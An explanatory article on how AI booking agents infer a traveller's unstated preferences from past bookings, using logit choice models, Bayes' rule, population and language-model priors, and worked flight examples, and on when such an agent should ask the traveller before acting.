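# Inferring a user's unstated preferences from past behaviour: how AI agents do it and when they can act on it

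## What inferring an unstated preference involves

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they have done before. Good secretaries do it, and so do the recommender systems of online shops. It has become a practical problem for AI agents because people now give them whole tasks, such as booking a flight, in a sentence or two that leaves most of the details open. The agent can guess the rest from the person's past behaviour, or it can ask.

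Suppose a traveller who lives in Athens tells an agent to book her a flight to London on 12 March. The agent has her last twelve bookings. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take nearly the same request as their example and point out that it omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the tolerance for layovers. A fuller list for this traveller might look like this:

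| Missing detail | What her twelve bookings offer |
|---|---|
| Seat | An aisle seat nearly every time |
| Tolerance for a stop | Mostly direct flights, some of them at a higher price |
| Time of day | A leaning towards mornings |
| Budget | The fares she paid on other dates and routes |
| Who is coming along | Nothing about this trip |
| Return date | Nothing about this trip |
| How early she must arrive | Nothing about this trip |

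Earlier bookings can show a user's habits in choosing seats and stops, but not their companions or return date for a particular journey in March, because those are specific to that journey. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *iPrefBench*, where an agent can infer a user's usual restaurant from past reservations, but only the user can supply tomorrow's time and party size, which they call ask-only information.

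The line is less clear than it looks in the table, because a fact about the trip can override a habit. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), which collects accounts from travellers and professional travel agents, includes the example of a mother who needed child-friendly places to eat when she planned a trip with her child. If the Athens traveller is bringing her daughter, two seats together may matter more to her than the aisle, whatever she chose on the twelve flights she took alone.

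### The parts of the guess

An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions for a user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model joined to external tools, which works step by step in an open-ended environment until it completes a task. For example, an agent can buy a flight, while a chatbot can only describe the options. The user's interaction history is what she chose, said and did before the current request. A latent preference is something she wants but has not stated, so the agent can only estimate it.

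In her most recent booking, she paid €240 for a direct flight when a flight with one stop cost €180. Those two flights were her choice set, the options available to her. The agent needs to know the choice set as well as the choice, because a direct ticket on its own might mean that she dislikes stops, or only that the airline sold nothing else that day. Knowing both options, the agent can tell that she paid €60 more and avoided a stop.

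To apply this to flights she has never seen, the agent needs a utility function, a rule that scores options by how much she values their features. A very simple one is

U = −price − w × (number of stops)

where w, in euros, is her willingness to pay to avoid a stop: the most money she would give up for that. Under this rule her direct flight scored −240 and the alternative scored −180 − w. If she compared the two and chose without a slip, w is at least 60.

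For 12 March the agent finds a direct flight at €290 and a one-stop flight at €200. The direct flight is better for her only if w is above 90. From her earlier choice, the agent knows only that w is above 60. She would be happier with the stop if w were 70 but annoyed by it if w were 150. So the agent has to assign probabilities to the possible values of w, and the quality of the booking depends on how well it does this.

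Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often its guesses are right. If a well-calibrated agent books a hundred flights, each with 80 per cent confidence that it has picked the one the traveller prefers, about eighty of the picks will be correct. An agent that states 80 per cent confidence but is right only 55 per cent of the time will go ahead in many cases where it should have stopped to check.

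All this assumes that w has a value for the agent to find, which may not be true. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011), Viappiani, Faltings and Pu start from the observation that people unfamiliar with the available options often construct their preferences as they learn about them. The Athens traveller may have no settled view on paying €90 to avoid a stop until she sees that price.

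### Recall, inference and the average customer

If she once told the agent that she always wants an aisle seat, the agent only has to find the remark and apply it. Xu and colleagues call such preferences explicit, and those an agent infers from behaviour or context implicit. They note that explicit statements carry a lot of information but that users make few of them. The agent can still lose or overlook the remark, but someone can then check what it did against what she said. Nobody can do this for w, because she never stated a figure.

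Inferring one user's preference also differs from predicting what the average customer would choose. Most passengers from Athens to London may take the cheaper flight, and an agent that knows nothing else about a traveller could reasonably rely on that, but it doesn't show what this traveller prefers. *Exploiting Re-ranking Information in a Case-Based Personal Travel Assistant* (Coyle and Cunningham, 2003) describes a flight recommender that gave every new user a default profile representing the average preferences of all its users, then adjusted the profile as the user made choices. Each profile holds weights that set how much each feature counts when the program compares flights. In the paper's sample file, the default weights are 8 for price and 12 for hops, but one user's weights have moved to 12 for price and 10 for hops. An agent that booked by the default would wrongly put hops ahead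 of price for this user.

### A wrong booking or a needless question

The agent can err by acting on a bad guess or by asking what it could have worked out. In the London case, if w is 70 and the agent buys the direct flight, the traveller pays €90 extra for something worth €70 to her, and is €20 worse off. If w is 150 and the agent buys the flight with a stop, she is €60 worse off. Buying only one non-refundable seat when her daughter is coming would cost her more than either of these mistakes. Answering an unnecessary question takes her half a minute at most, but she handed over the task to avoid such questions, and after ten of them she might as well have booked the flight herself. As Ning and colleagues put it, an agent that asks for what the history already contains "defeats the purpose of autonomy".

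Dong and colleagues put both errors on one scale by writing the value of the outcome as U(θ, a) − c(H), where θ is the user's true goals and preferences, a is the action the agent takes, H is the conversation before it, and c is the time and effort the conversation took from the user. A wrong booking lowers U and a needless question raises c, so both reduce the value. An agent that only maximized U would keep asking questions as long as any answer might improve the booking, while only minimizing c would lead it never to ask.

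With a given body of evidence, the agent can do little except choose how confident it must be before it acts. If it requires more confidence, it makes fewer wrong bookings but asks more questions, many of which only confirm what it was about to do. When Ning and colleagues added a separate clarification phase, their agents obtained more of the details only the user could give and completed more tasks correctly, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

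Better evidence eases the trade-off, and so do better ways of eliciting preferences. Viappiani and colleagues studied search tools that show a few options and invite the user to criticise them. They added options chosen to prompt users to state preferences they had not yet mentioned, and measured accuracy by whether people kept their choice after reviewing all the available options. In tests that included a supervised study with 40 users, the added options raised accuracy by up to 78 per cent for about the same effort. According to *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, human travel agents ask clients to recount memorable moments from past trips, so that one question yields evidence on many preferences.

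However, asking does not guarantee a true answer. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a student looking for cheap, unfurnished housing near the university. The tool asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She does not care, but apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she says "apartment", and the tool steers her away from the studio that would have suited her best. A badly chosen question can therefore both waste the user's effort and lead to a worse match.

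To book well from past behaviour, an agent has to treat each past choice as evidence, taking into account what else was on offer and how often people choose against their own preferences. For a traveller it knows little about, it needs starting assumptions and a sound way to revise them as it sees more choices. Bayes' rule is the standard method for this revision. The agent also has to allow for what bookings don't show, and turn months of stored history into something it can use when a request arrives. Then it must decide whether to ask the user or act. Finding out how often the result is what the user wanted requires measurement.

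### From calendar clerks to booking agents

AI agents inferred preferences from behaviour before they were built on language models. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two assistants built at the MIT Media Laboratory, one for email and one for scheduling meetings, that learned by watching the user. The alternatives at the time were for users to write rules for their own agents, which demanded too much of them, or for engineers to enter the knowledge by hand, which was laborious and left the agent unable to adapt.

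Their agent stored each situation together with what the user did in it. When a new message or invitation arrived, the agent looked for the most similar situations in memory, giving more weight to features that had correlated with the user's past actions, and predicted an action from the closest few. It also computed a confidence score, which was higher when the nearest memory supporting the prediction was much closer than the nearest one contradicting it, and when the agent had many close memories to go on. The agent offered a suggestion if its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold. If its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without approval and kept a report for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, and could demand more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

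Maes and Kozierok tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems from simulated users. The agents came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. This difference helps in setting a confidence threshold, but it doesn't establish calibration, because an agent could still overstate its chances of being right throughout. Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to learn more slowly from real users, who are less consistent. They also said the approach works only if the user's behaviour is repetitive and differs from that of other users. Meeting invitations easily satisfy the first condition, but flights satisfy it only for people who fly a lot.

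The Automated Travel Assistant, a flight-booking system that Linden, Hanks and Lesh described in 1997, learned a user's preferences through conversation. According to Viappiani and colleagues, it showed the user example flights, including some with extreme values on certain attributes, and added each of the user's criticisms to an explicit model of their preferences. Its evidence came from the current session, so the user had to be present and willing to comment.

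A group at Trinity College Dublin took the other approach. *Case-based User Profiling in a Personal Travel Assistant* (Waszkiewicz and Cunningham, 1999) proposed a flight assistant that built its user profile from past behaviour, and Coyle and Cunningham later developed the idea into the recommender with the default profile. It learned without asking for ratings or reasons because its designers thought such questions would bore or frustrate customers. When a user picked one flight from a set of offers, the program assumed the user preferred it to all the others. The choice didn't show how the user would rank the rejected flights, so the program assumed the user would prefer those more similar to the chosen one and rated them accordingly on a scale from zero to ten. Coyle and Cunningham acknowledged that only data from real users could confirm this second assumption.

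Coyle's (2004) evaluation of the system, in *Making Personalised Flight Recommendations using Implicit Feedback*, supported his view that a user's preferences change with the context of the trip, such as its length. A preference learned from weekend breaks may therefore not hold for a month abroad. Coyle also tried to fill gaps in one user's history with what the program had learned from other users, but this worked less well than he had hoped.

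Coyle's program ranked about thirty offers at a time and left the choice to the user, so a poor guess meant some extra scrolling. Current assistants can also make bookings. Otto the Agent, from a Seattle company, finished more than a year of beta testing in early December 2025. *Travel's Next Competitive Fault Lines*, a newsletter from the law firm Foster Garvey, describes it as an assistant that learns business travellers' habits and applies them when it plans and books flights and hotels. Travellers can book without leaving the platform, so the same software infers their preferences and handles the purchase.

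## How a past choice becomes evidence about a preference

An agent can be sure that the London traveller's w is above 60 only if she chose without making a mistake. But people book in a hurry, miss the cheaper flight, or have a reason that day which the booking record doesn't show. An agent can allow for this by working out how probable the booking would have been if w were 50 and if w were 150, then shifting its belief towards the values that make the booking more probable.

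### The probability of a choice

The agent first needs a utility function. The usual one is linear:

U(j) = b₁x₁(j) + b₂x₂(j) + … + bₙxₙ(j)

Here j is a flight, x₁(j) to xₙ(j) are its features, such as price and number of stops, and b₁ to bₙ are the weights this traveller puts on them. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses this form for agents that learn from a user's choices, and notes that the weights have no natural units. Doubling all of them leaves the ranking of flights unchanged. The rule in the London example sets the units by fixing the weight on price at −1, so every score is in money and the weight on a stop is −w.

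A random utility model adds choice noise. It assumes that the traveller picks the flight with the highest U(j) + ε(j), where ε(j) is a random term that covers slips and anything else the agent cannot see. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing flight j takes a simple form called the multinomial logit:

P(j | w, C) = exp(U(j)/s) / Σₖ exp(U(k)/s)

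The bar means "given", C is the choice set, exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every flight k in C. The scale s sets the amount of noise. With only a direct and a one-stop flight to choose from, the formula shrinks to

P(direct | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − d)/s))

where d is the extra price of the direct flight. If d equals w, the traveller is as likely to take one flight as the other. If s is $40 and the direct flight is better for him by $40, he takes it 73 per cent of the time. An advantage of $120 raises that to 95 per cent.

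Many papers replace s with a parameter β or μ equal to 1/s, so a higher value means less noise. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that with unlimited noise every option is equally likely, and with no noise the person always takes the option with the highest utility. It also shows that only the product of μ and the weights can be inferred from choices, so someone with strong preferences and a lot of noise can behave exactly like someone with weak preferences and little noise. Fixing the weight on price removes this ambiguity, but the agent still has to estimate s or assume a value for it.

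### Two origins of the same formula

The economist Daniel McFadden presented the model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). In a retrospective for Access Magazine, he recalls that transport planners then forecast traffic between zones of a city without modelling how individuals chose. Drawing on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, he modelled the choices of individual travellers, and tested the method on BART, the San Francisco rail system, before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use buses. Errors like these can cancel out over a whole city, but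 an agent with only twelve bookings from one person can't assume they will.

Computer scientists came to the formula through inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. It tries to recover a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, from examples of what a person or expert does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields independently arrived at the same choice probabilities. The "softmax policy" of reinforcement learning is McFadden's logit under another name, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out. Both fields mostly study sequences of decisions, in which each step affects the next, and booking a flight is the simple case with one step. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn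 how travellers trade off time, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They also stress that both fields face the same difficulty, because several different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The logit runs from preferences to choices, and the agent needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this:

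P(w | c, C) = P(c | w, C) × P(w) / P(c | C)

Here c is the choice the agent observed. The prior, P(w), is the probability the agent gave to a value of w before seeing the choice. The likelihood, P(c | w, C), is the probability of that choice if w were the true value, and it comes from the logit. The posterior, P(w | c, C), is the probability the agent gives to w after seeing the choice. Dividing by the denominator, which is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidate values, makes the posteriors add up to 1.

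In this example, an agent estimates how much a traveller from Boston would pay to avoid a stop. It considers only three values, $0, $50 and $150, and gives each a probability of one third. A real agent could usually start from better priors, such as ones based on what most travellers pay, but equal priors keep the arithmetic simple. The scale is $40.

In his first booking, he takes a direct flight that costs $80 more than the one-stop. If w is 150, the direct flight is better for him by $70. Dividing 70 by 40 gives 1.75, so the likelihood of his choice is 1/(1 + exp(−1.75)), or 0.852. The other two rows work the same way.

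| w | Prior | Likelihood of taking the direct flight | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.333 | 0.119 | 0.040 | 9% |
| $50 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.107 | 25% |
| $150 | 0.333 | 0.852 | 0.284 | 66% |

The products add up to 0.431. Dividing 0.284 by 0.431 gives 0.66, the agent's updated probability that he strongly dislikes stops. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that he doesn't.

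On his second booking, the direct flight costs $120 more, and he takes the one-stop. The posterior from the first booking becomes the prior for the second.

| w | Prior | Likelihood of refusing the direct flight | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.092 | 0.953 | 0.088 | 17% |
| $50 | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.212 | 41% |
| $150 | 0.659 | 0.321 | 0.212 | 41% |

The agent now has twice as much evidence but is less sure, because none of the three values fits both bookings. If w is 50, he made a $30 mistake the first time by paying $80 for something worth $50 to him. If w is 150, he made a $30 mistake the second time by refusing to pay $120 for something worth $150 to him. These two values are equally likely because the mistakes are the same size. A w of 0 remains less likely because it would mean he wasted $80 on the first booking.

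Any value between $80 and $120 would explain both bookings without assuming the traveller made a mistake, but the agent's list has no value in that range. If the list had included $100 from the start, with all four values equally likely, $100 would now have a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 26 per cent each for $50 and $150. So only part of the agent's doubt comes from the traveller's behaviour, and the rest comes from a list of candidates that is too coarse.

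The order of the bookings doesn't affect the agent's final probabilities, as long as his preference stays the same and each slip is independent of the last. If he had refused the $120 premium first, the intermediate probabilities would have been 45, 40 and 15 per cent, but the final ones would have been the same.

### Why some bookings are more informative than others

A booking separates two values of w only if people with those values would have acted differently. This depends largely on the price gap. Starting again from equal priors, the agent would end up with these posteriors after a single booking:

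| What the traveller does | w = $0 | w = $50 | w = $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a direct flight costing $100 more | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| Takes a direct flight costing $100 less | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Refuses a direct flight costing $400 more | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Takes a direct flight costing $400 more | 2% | 7% | 90% |

Almost everyone takes a direct flight when it is cheaper and refuses one that costs $400 more, so the agent learns almost nothing from either choice. A price gap of $100 is halfway between $50 and $150, so whichever flight he takes helps the agent judge which value of w is more likely. Even with a w of 150, he would make the booking in the last row only about twice in a thousand times. Although such a booking looks like the strongest evidence, an agent that finds one should suspect a cause outside the model, such as his employer paying.

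A choice is also easier to interpret if the flights differ in only one feature. Suppose the direct flight in the first booking had left in the morning and the one-stop in the evening, and that a morning departure is worth either nothing or $100 to him, with equal probability. He might then have chosen the direct flight to avoid a stop or to leave in the morning. The posterior for w = 150 rises only to 49 per cent, instead of 66, and the probability that he values mornings rises from 50 to 66 per cent. If both flights have one stop, the −w terms cancel and his choice gives no evidence about w.

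People infer each other's preferences in much the same way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant, but if it was also the only one with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. In their first experiment, 85 students each ranked 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made, by how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked, or could tolerate, one particular item. The choices were between bags of candy for about half the students and between sets of electric shocks for the rest.

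The researchers compared these rankings with those of a logit model inverted by Bayes' rule and not fitted to the students' answers. The rank correlation was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. Students ranked highest the card on which someone chose candy X over four other single candies. They gave a low rank to a choice of four candies, including X, over a single different one, since nearly everyone would take the four. Ranking the cards by likelihood alone gave a correlation of −0.51 for candies, because the likelihood doesn't account for how probable the choice was regardless of what the person liked. A model with normally distributed noise did almost as well as the logit, so the exact shape of the noise mattered little.

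Psychologists had earlier explained such judgements by rules of thumb. Two of these were that a choice is stronger evidence of a preference for X when the chosen option has few other attractions, and when the person gave up many attractions to get it. These rules conflict when one person gives up more than another but also gets more besides X. Bayes' rule weighs both factors automatically, and in a second experiment the participants' average judgement leaned in the direction it predicted.

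The result for shocks is relevant here because fares and stops are also things people want to avoid. Rankings in the shock group were less consistent, and for 21 of the 39 students whose data the researchers kept, a simple rule using one feature of the choice matched their answers better than the Bayesian model did. This result describes how onlookers interpret choices, but does not show that an agent should interpret them the same way.

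### Why the agent should keep the whole distribution

After the first booking, the most probable value of w for the Boston traveller is 150. Suppose he now asks for another flight, and the direct one costs $130 more than the one-stop. An agent that used only the most probable value would buy the direct flight, expecting to leave him $20 better off. But under all three probabilities, he has a 66 per cent chance of gaining $20, a 25 per cent chance of losing $80 and a 9 per cent chance of losing $130. The direct flight would leave him about $19 worse off on average, so the one-stop is the better purchase.

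This average, called expected utility, is the sum of an option's utilities under each possible preference, each weighted by that preference's probability. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) uses it to define the ideal assistant in a flight-recommendation task. In each round, the assistant sees three flights and learns which one the user prefers. It updates its probabilities after each round and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

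With a linear utility function, the agent can find that flight from the average value of w alone, which is $111 after the first booking and $83 after the second. But it needs the full distribution to judge the risk of a wrong choice, and so whether to ask the traveller first. Suppose that after the second booking the direct flight costs $100 more than the one-stop. The agent should buy the one-stop, but there is a 41 per cent chance that this leaves the traveller $50 worse off than the direct flight would have. An agent certain that w is $83 would make the same purchase with no such risk, and would have no reason to ask him anything.

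Throwing away the other values also prevents the agent from learning from later choices. If it had set w to 150 after the first booking and given every other value a probability of zero, the second booking could not have changed its estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero.

### What happens without choice noise

If s shrinks to zero, the likelihood of every choice becomes 1 or 0 (leaving ties aside). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that each choice then acts as a hard constraint requiring the reward function to score the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. For the Boston traveller, the first booking rules out 0 and 50, so the agent becomes certain that w is 150. The second booking rules out 150, the only value left, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the agent has no posterior.

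Small but positive values of s avoid the breakdown but still cause trouble:

| Scale s | Posterior for $0, $50, $150 after booking one | After booking two |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 31%, 33%, 37% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| $40 | 9%, 25%, 66% | 17%, 41%, 41% |
| $10 | under 1%, 5%, 95% | under 1%, 50%, 50% |
| $0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | none |

With s at $10, one booking moves the agent from near certainty to an even split. If it had bought a non-refundable ticket just before that booking, it would have done so with far too much confidence. With s at $400, it learns almost nothing. A few bookings are often not enough to estimate s reliably, so an agent's confidence may depend heavily on the value its designers picked.

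Noise also explains why repeated choices matter. Under the no-noise model, booking the same direct flight at the same premium a second time adds no evidence. With s at $40, three such bookings at $80 extra would raise the probability of w = 150 from 66 to 95 per cent, because he is unlikely to have chosen by mistake every time. Jern and colleagues tested which of these assumptions people make. They showed 30 participants eight pairs of choices that are equally informative under a no-noise model, including pairs in which one person had made the same choice more often. In all eight, participants on average saw stronger evidence where the noisy model predicted it.

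Language models may allow for too little noise in people's choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people had chosen, in nearly 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. On the candy version of Jern's ranking task, however, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.97. So a model can interpret a choice as a human onlooker would and still expect the person to be more consistent than they are. An agent with that expectation would behave like the one with s at $10.

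### Words as evidence

A traveller's request to the agent is also a choice. Jeon and colleagues propose treating almost any behaviour as one. To do so, an agent needs the set of things the person could have done and a way to translate each into an outcome it can score. If a traveller cancels a booking the agent drafted, he could have let it through, so cancelling is evidence that he preferred not to have that ticket. For a request, the options are the other sentences he might have used. He never sees these options as a list, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent that gets the list wrong may draw worse conclusions.

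*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied requests with a flight-booking game called FlightPref. Online workers played in pairs, one as the traveller and one as the assistant. The game gave the traveller secret weights on eight flight features. In the first round both players saw three flights, and the traveller described the best one in words. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could pick one or ask for another description. A wrong pick cost both players points, so the traveller had a reason to help the assistant with future rounds as well as the present one.

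One such description, "the flight with the most stops", both identifies the flight and suggests why the traveller wants it. If that flight is also the most expensive and arrives latest, the choice alone could reflect a liking for high prices, late arrivals or stops, but the wording suggests that the traveller likes stops. Few real travellers want more stops, but the game set players' preference weights at random, so some players did.

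The model Lin and colleagues built uses both kinds of evidence in its likelihood:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is what the traveller said and θ is the list of weights. P_action is the probability that someone with those weights would use these words to get the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that they would use them to describe their tastes in general. The number α sets how much each probability counts, and its value of 0.5 weights them equally. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities of θ after each message, as it did for w after each booking. The model assumes no choice noise in which flight the traveller has in mind, which is reasonable in a game where players know their exact weights and nearly always describe the best flight.

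To test the model, the researchers generated 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often the inferred weights led to the same choice of flight as the true ones. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model was right 52.8 per cent of the time using only the flight each message referred to, 57.8 per cent using only the descriptive content of the words, and 59.1 per cent using both. For comparison, knowing three of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest gives 60.2 per cent.

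The wording helped most when the model had few messages to learn from. People kept mentioning the features they cared about most, so later messages repeated much of the same information. Each new flight they wanted, however, gave some information about all eight features. In the Boston case, "I hate connections" would quickly rule out a w of 0, but it would take bookings at different prices to tell whether he would pay $50 or $150 to avoid one.

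A phrase like "i like the cheap jetblue flight" remains ambiguous, because the traveller may like JetBlue or may only be using the name to identify a flight. Lin and colleagues estimated how much this ambiguity lowers accuracy by letting a program choose, in every round, whichever of the two readings gave the better result. Accuracy rose to 62.9 per cent. A real agent could not choose this way, because it would need to know the traveller's true preferences to tell which reading was better.

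## What the agent assumes before it knows the user

A newly installed agent has no bookings to learn from, which researchers call the cold start problem. Until the user's first booking, its estimate of their preferences comes entirely from its prior, and the prior still affects the estimate a good deal after a few bookings. The agent in the Boston example gave its three values of w equal probabilities, but it could instead have based the probabilities on what other travellers pay to avoid a stop, or on a language model's estimate.

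### Equal probabilities

An agent that treats every candidate value as equally likely is still guessing, and its guess depends on which values its designers listed rather than on any knowledge of travellers. The average of $0, $50 and $150 is about $67, so the agent would buy a new user any direct flight that costs less than $67 extra. If its designers had listed $0, $200 and $400, it would pay up to $200 extra.

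This kind of start does less harm if the agent can ask questions before it recommends anything. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that scores how much a new user likes each item from 0 to 1. It begins with every score equally likely, so each item's expected score is 0.5 and the program has no reason to recommend one over another. It then asks, for example, whether the user wants a children's film, and uses the answer to infer which items the user would like. One clear "like" raises an item's expected score to two thirds, and another raises it to three quarters. In simulated conversations, ten questions were enough for it to rank items better than larger language models that ran the whole conversation themselves, though that is too many questions to ask someone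 booking one flight.

### Borrowing from other travellers

If a company has records of other customers' choices, it can use a hierarchical Bayes model. The model assumes that each person's choices depend on that person's preferences, and that different people's preferences are spread around a population average. The program estimates the average and the spread from everyone's choices and uses them as the prior for each individual. Rossi and Allenby (2003) explain in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that marketing researchers took up the method because they have data on many households but seldom more than 20 purchases from any one household in a product category.

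*Modeling demographic and unobserved heterogeneity in air passengers' sensitivity to service attributes* (Warburg, Bhat and Adler, 2006) estimated such an average for flights, using a 2001 survey of American air travellers. Each business traveller compared the itinerary of a recent trip with ten alternatives, one at a time. Business travellers would pay $76 on average to avoid a connection, but the amount varied widely from person to person.

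To see how an agent combines the average with one user's record, suppose that w has a mean of $60 in the population and a standard deviation of $40. Treat each booking as a noisy reading of the user's own w, with a standard deviation of $80. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule gives

estimate = (1 − k) × population mean + k × personal average

k = n / (n + 80²/40²) = n / (n + 4)

where n is the number of bookings and k is the weight on the user's own record. With four bookings, k is one half. If those four readings average $140, the estimate is halfway between 60 and 140, which is $100. The table shows what happens if the personal average stays at $140 as bookings accumulate.

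| Bookings | Weight on the user's record | Estimate of w | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $60 | $40 |
| 1 | 20% | $76 | $36 |
| 4 | 50% | $100 | $28 |
| 12 | 75% | $120 | $20 |
| 36 | 90% | $132 | $13 |

A real booking is less informative than a reading in dollars, because it shows only which option the user chose at a given price gap. The program therefore uses the logit likelihood, but the estimate still moves towards the population average in the same way. If the Boston agent had known that 20 per cent of travellers have a w of $0, 60 per cent a w of $50 and 20 per cent a w of $150, its starting average would also have been $60. After the user paid $80 extra for a direct flight, the probabilities would have been 6, 50 and 44 per cent, instead of the 9, 25 and 66 per cent produced by equal priors. The user's average w would have been $91 instead of $111. If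 the next direct flight cost $100 more than the one-stop, the agent with population priors would buy the one-stop, while the agent with equal priors would buy the direct flight.

Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is most useful for extreme records, such as that of a user who bought the direct flight every time, always at a premium. The likelihood of her bookings keeps rising however large w gets, so the record alone gives no best estimate. The population prior keeps the estimate plausible. But the same pull makes the estimate too low for a user who really would pay $300, since a normal distribution gives such people almost no probability. Rossi and Allenby also warn that a normal prior can hide a split in the population. If half of all travellers would pay nothing to avoid a stop and the other half $150, the prior would centre on $75, which is wrong for both groups.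 A mixture of several normal distributions can represent both.

### A language model's estimate

A new service has no records of other customers. Arcanjo and colleagues propose Agentic-Priors, a method that instead uses a language model's general knowledge of how people choose. Since the weights in a utility function have no natural units, the method prompts the model to express trade-offs in money.

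One of their tests uses a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed maglev line that would have competed with trains and cars in Switzerland. The prompt describes a traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel, and how much extra she would pay to take the train instead of the maglev if both had the same travel time and fare. An estimate of 30 francs an hour is half a franc a minute, so a minute of travel gets a weight of −0.5 and a franc gets −1. For the Boston traveller, the model would estimate how much he would pay to avoid a stop, which is w itself.

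The method divides all the weights by the standard deviation of the prices on offer, which amounts to setting the noise scale s to that standard deviation. It then places a normal distribution of fixed width around each weight and updates these distributions by Bayes' rule after every choice. Where the data contain no usable prices, the model rates each feature from −100 to +100.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 test users from each. Only the London data record real trips, and the other six datasets come from surveys with hypothetical options. The table gives the percentage of choices each prior predicted correctly before the program had seen any from that user. The hierarchical models had learned from 284 to 1,204 other people.

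| Choice | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, with user facts | Hierarchical Bayes | Hierarchical Bayes, with user facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro, train or car | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
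| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

When the language model was given facts about the user, its prior beat the uninformed one on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are partly due to the weakness of the uninformed prior. It centres every weight on zero, so it doesn't include even a preference for lower prices, and it did worse than picking at random on the Swissmetro and London data. Much of the language model's advantage may therefore come from including travellers' preference for cheap and fast options. A single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy for London trips, electric cars and beer, but left a gap of 2 to 4 points for Swissmetro, US cars and credit cards.

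To measure how much the prior was worth, the researchers fitted hierarchical models to surveys of increasing size and looked for the point at which these models predicted choices better than the language model. Their main measure was log-loss, which is higher the less probability a program gave to the option the person chose. The loss is 0.22 if the program gave that option 80 per cent, and 3.0 if it gave it 5 per cent. By this measure the prior was worth about 6 to 40 surveyed users, depending on the dataset. In accuracy it was worth at most about six, except for beer, where it was worth about 65. An airline or booking site with a few hundred customers on record would do better to use those records rather than the prior.

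Arcanjo and colleagues also had the language model predict the choices directly, without a utility function or Bayes' rule, by putting the user facts and all the choices so far into its prompt. This was never significantly more accurate than Agentic-Priors. It trailed by the most, 18 points, on London trips before there were any choices to include, and on other datasets it fell behind by up to 17 points as choices were added. So the same model can contain useful information about people's trade-offs and still use it poorly when predicting choices directly.

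These results come from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. Seven other open-weight models did about as well in most comparisons, although one, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large amounts of money on two of the three datasets. The researchers did not test any of the leading commercial models.

### How wide the prior should be

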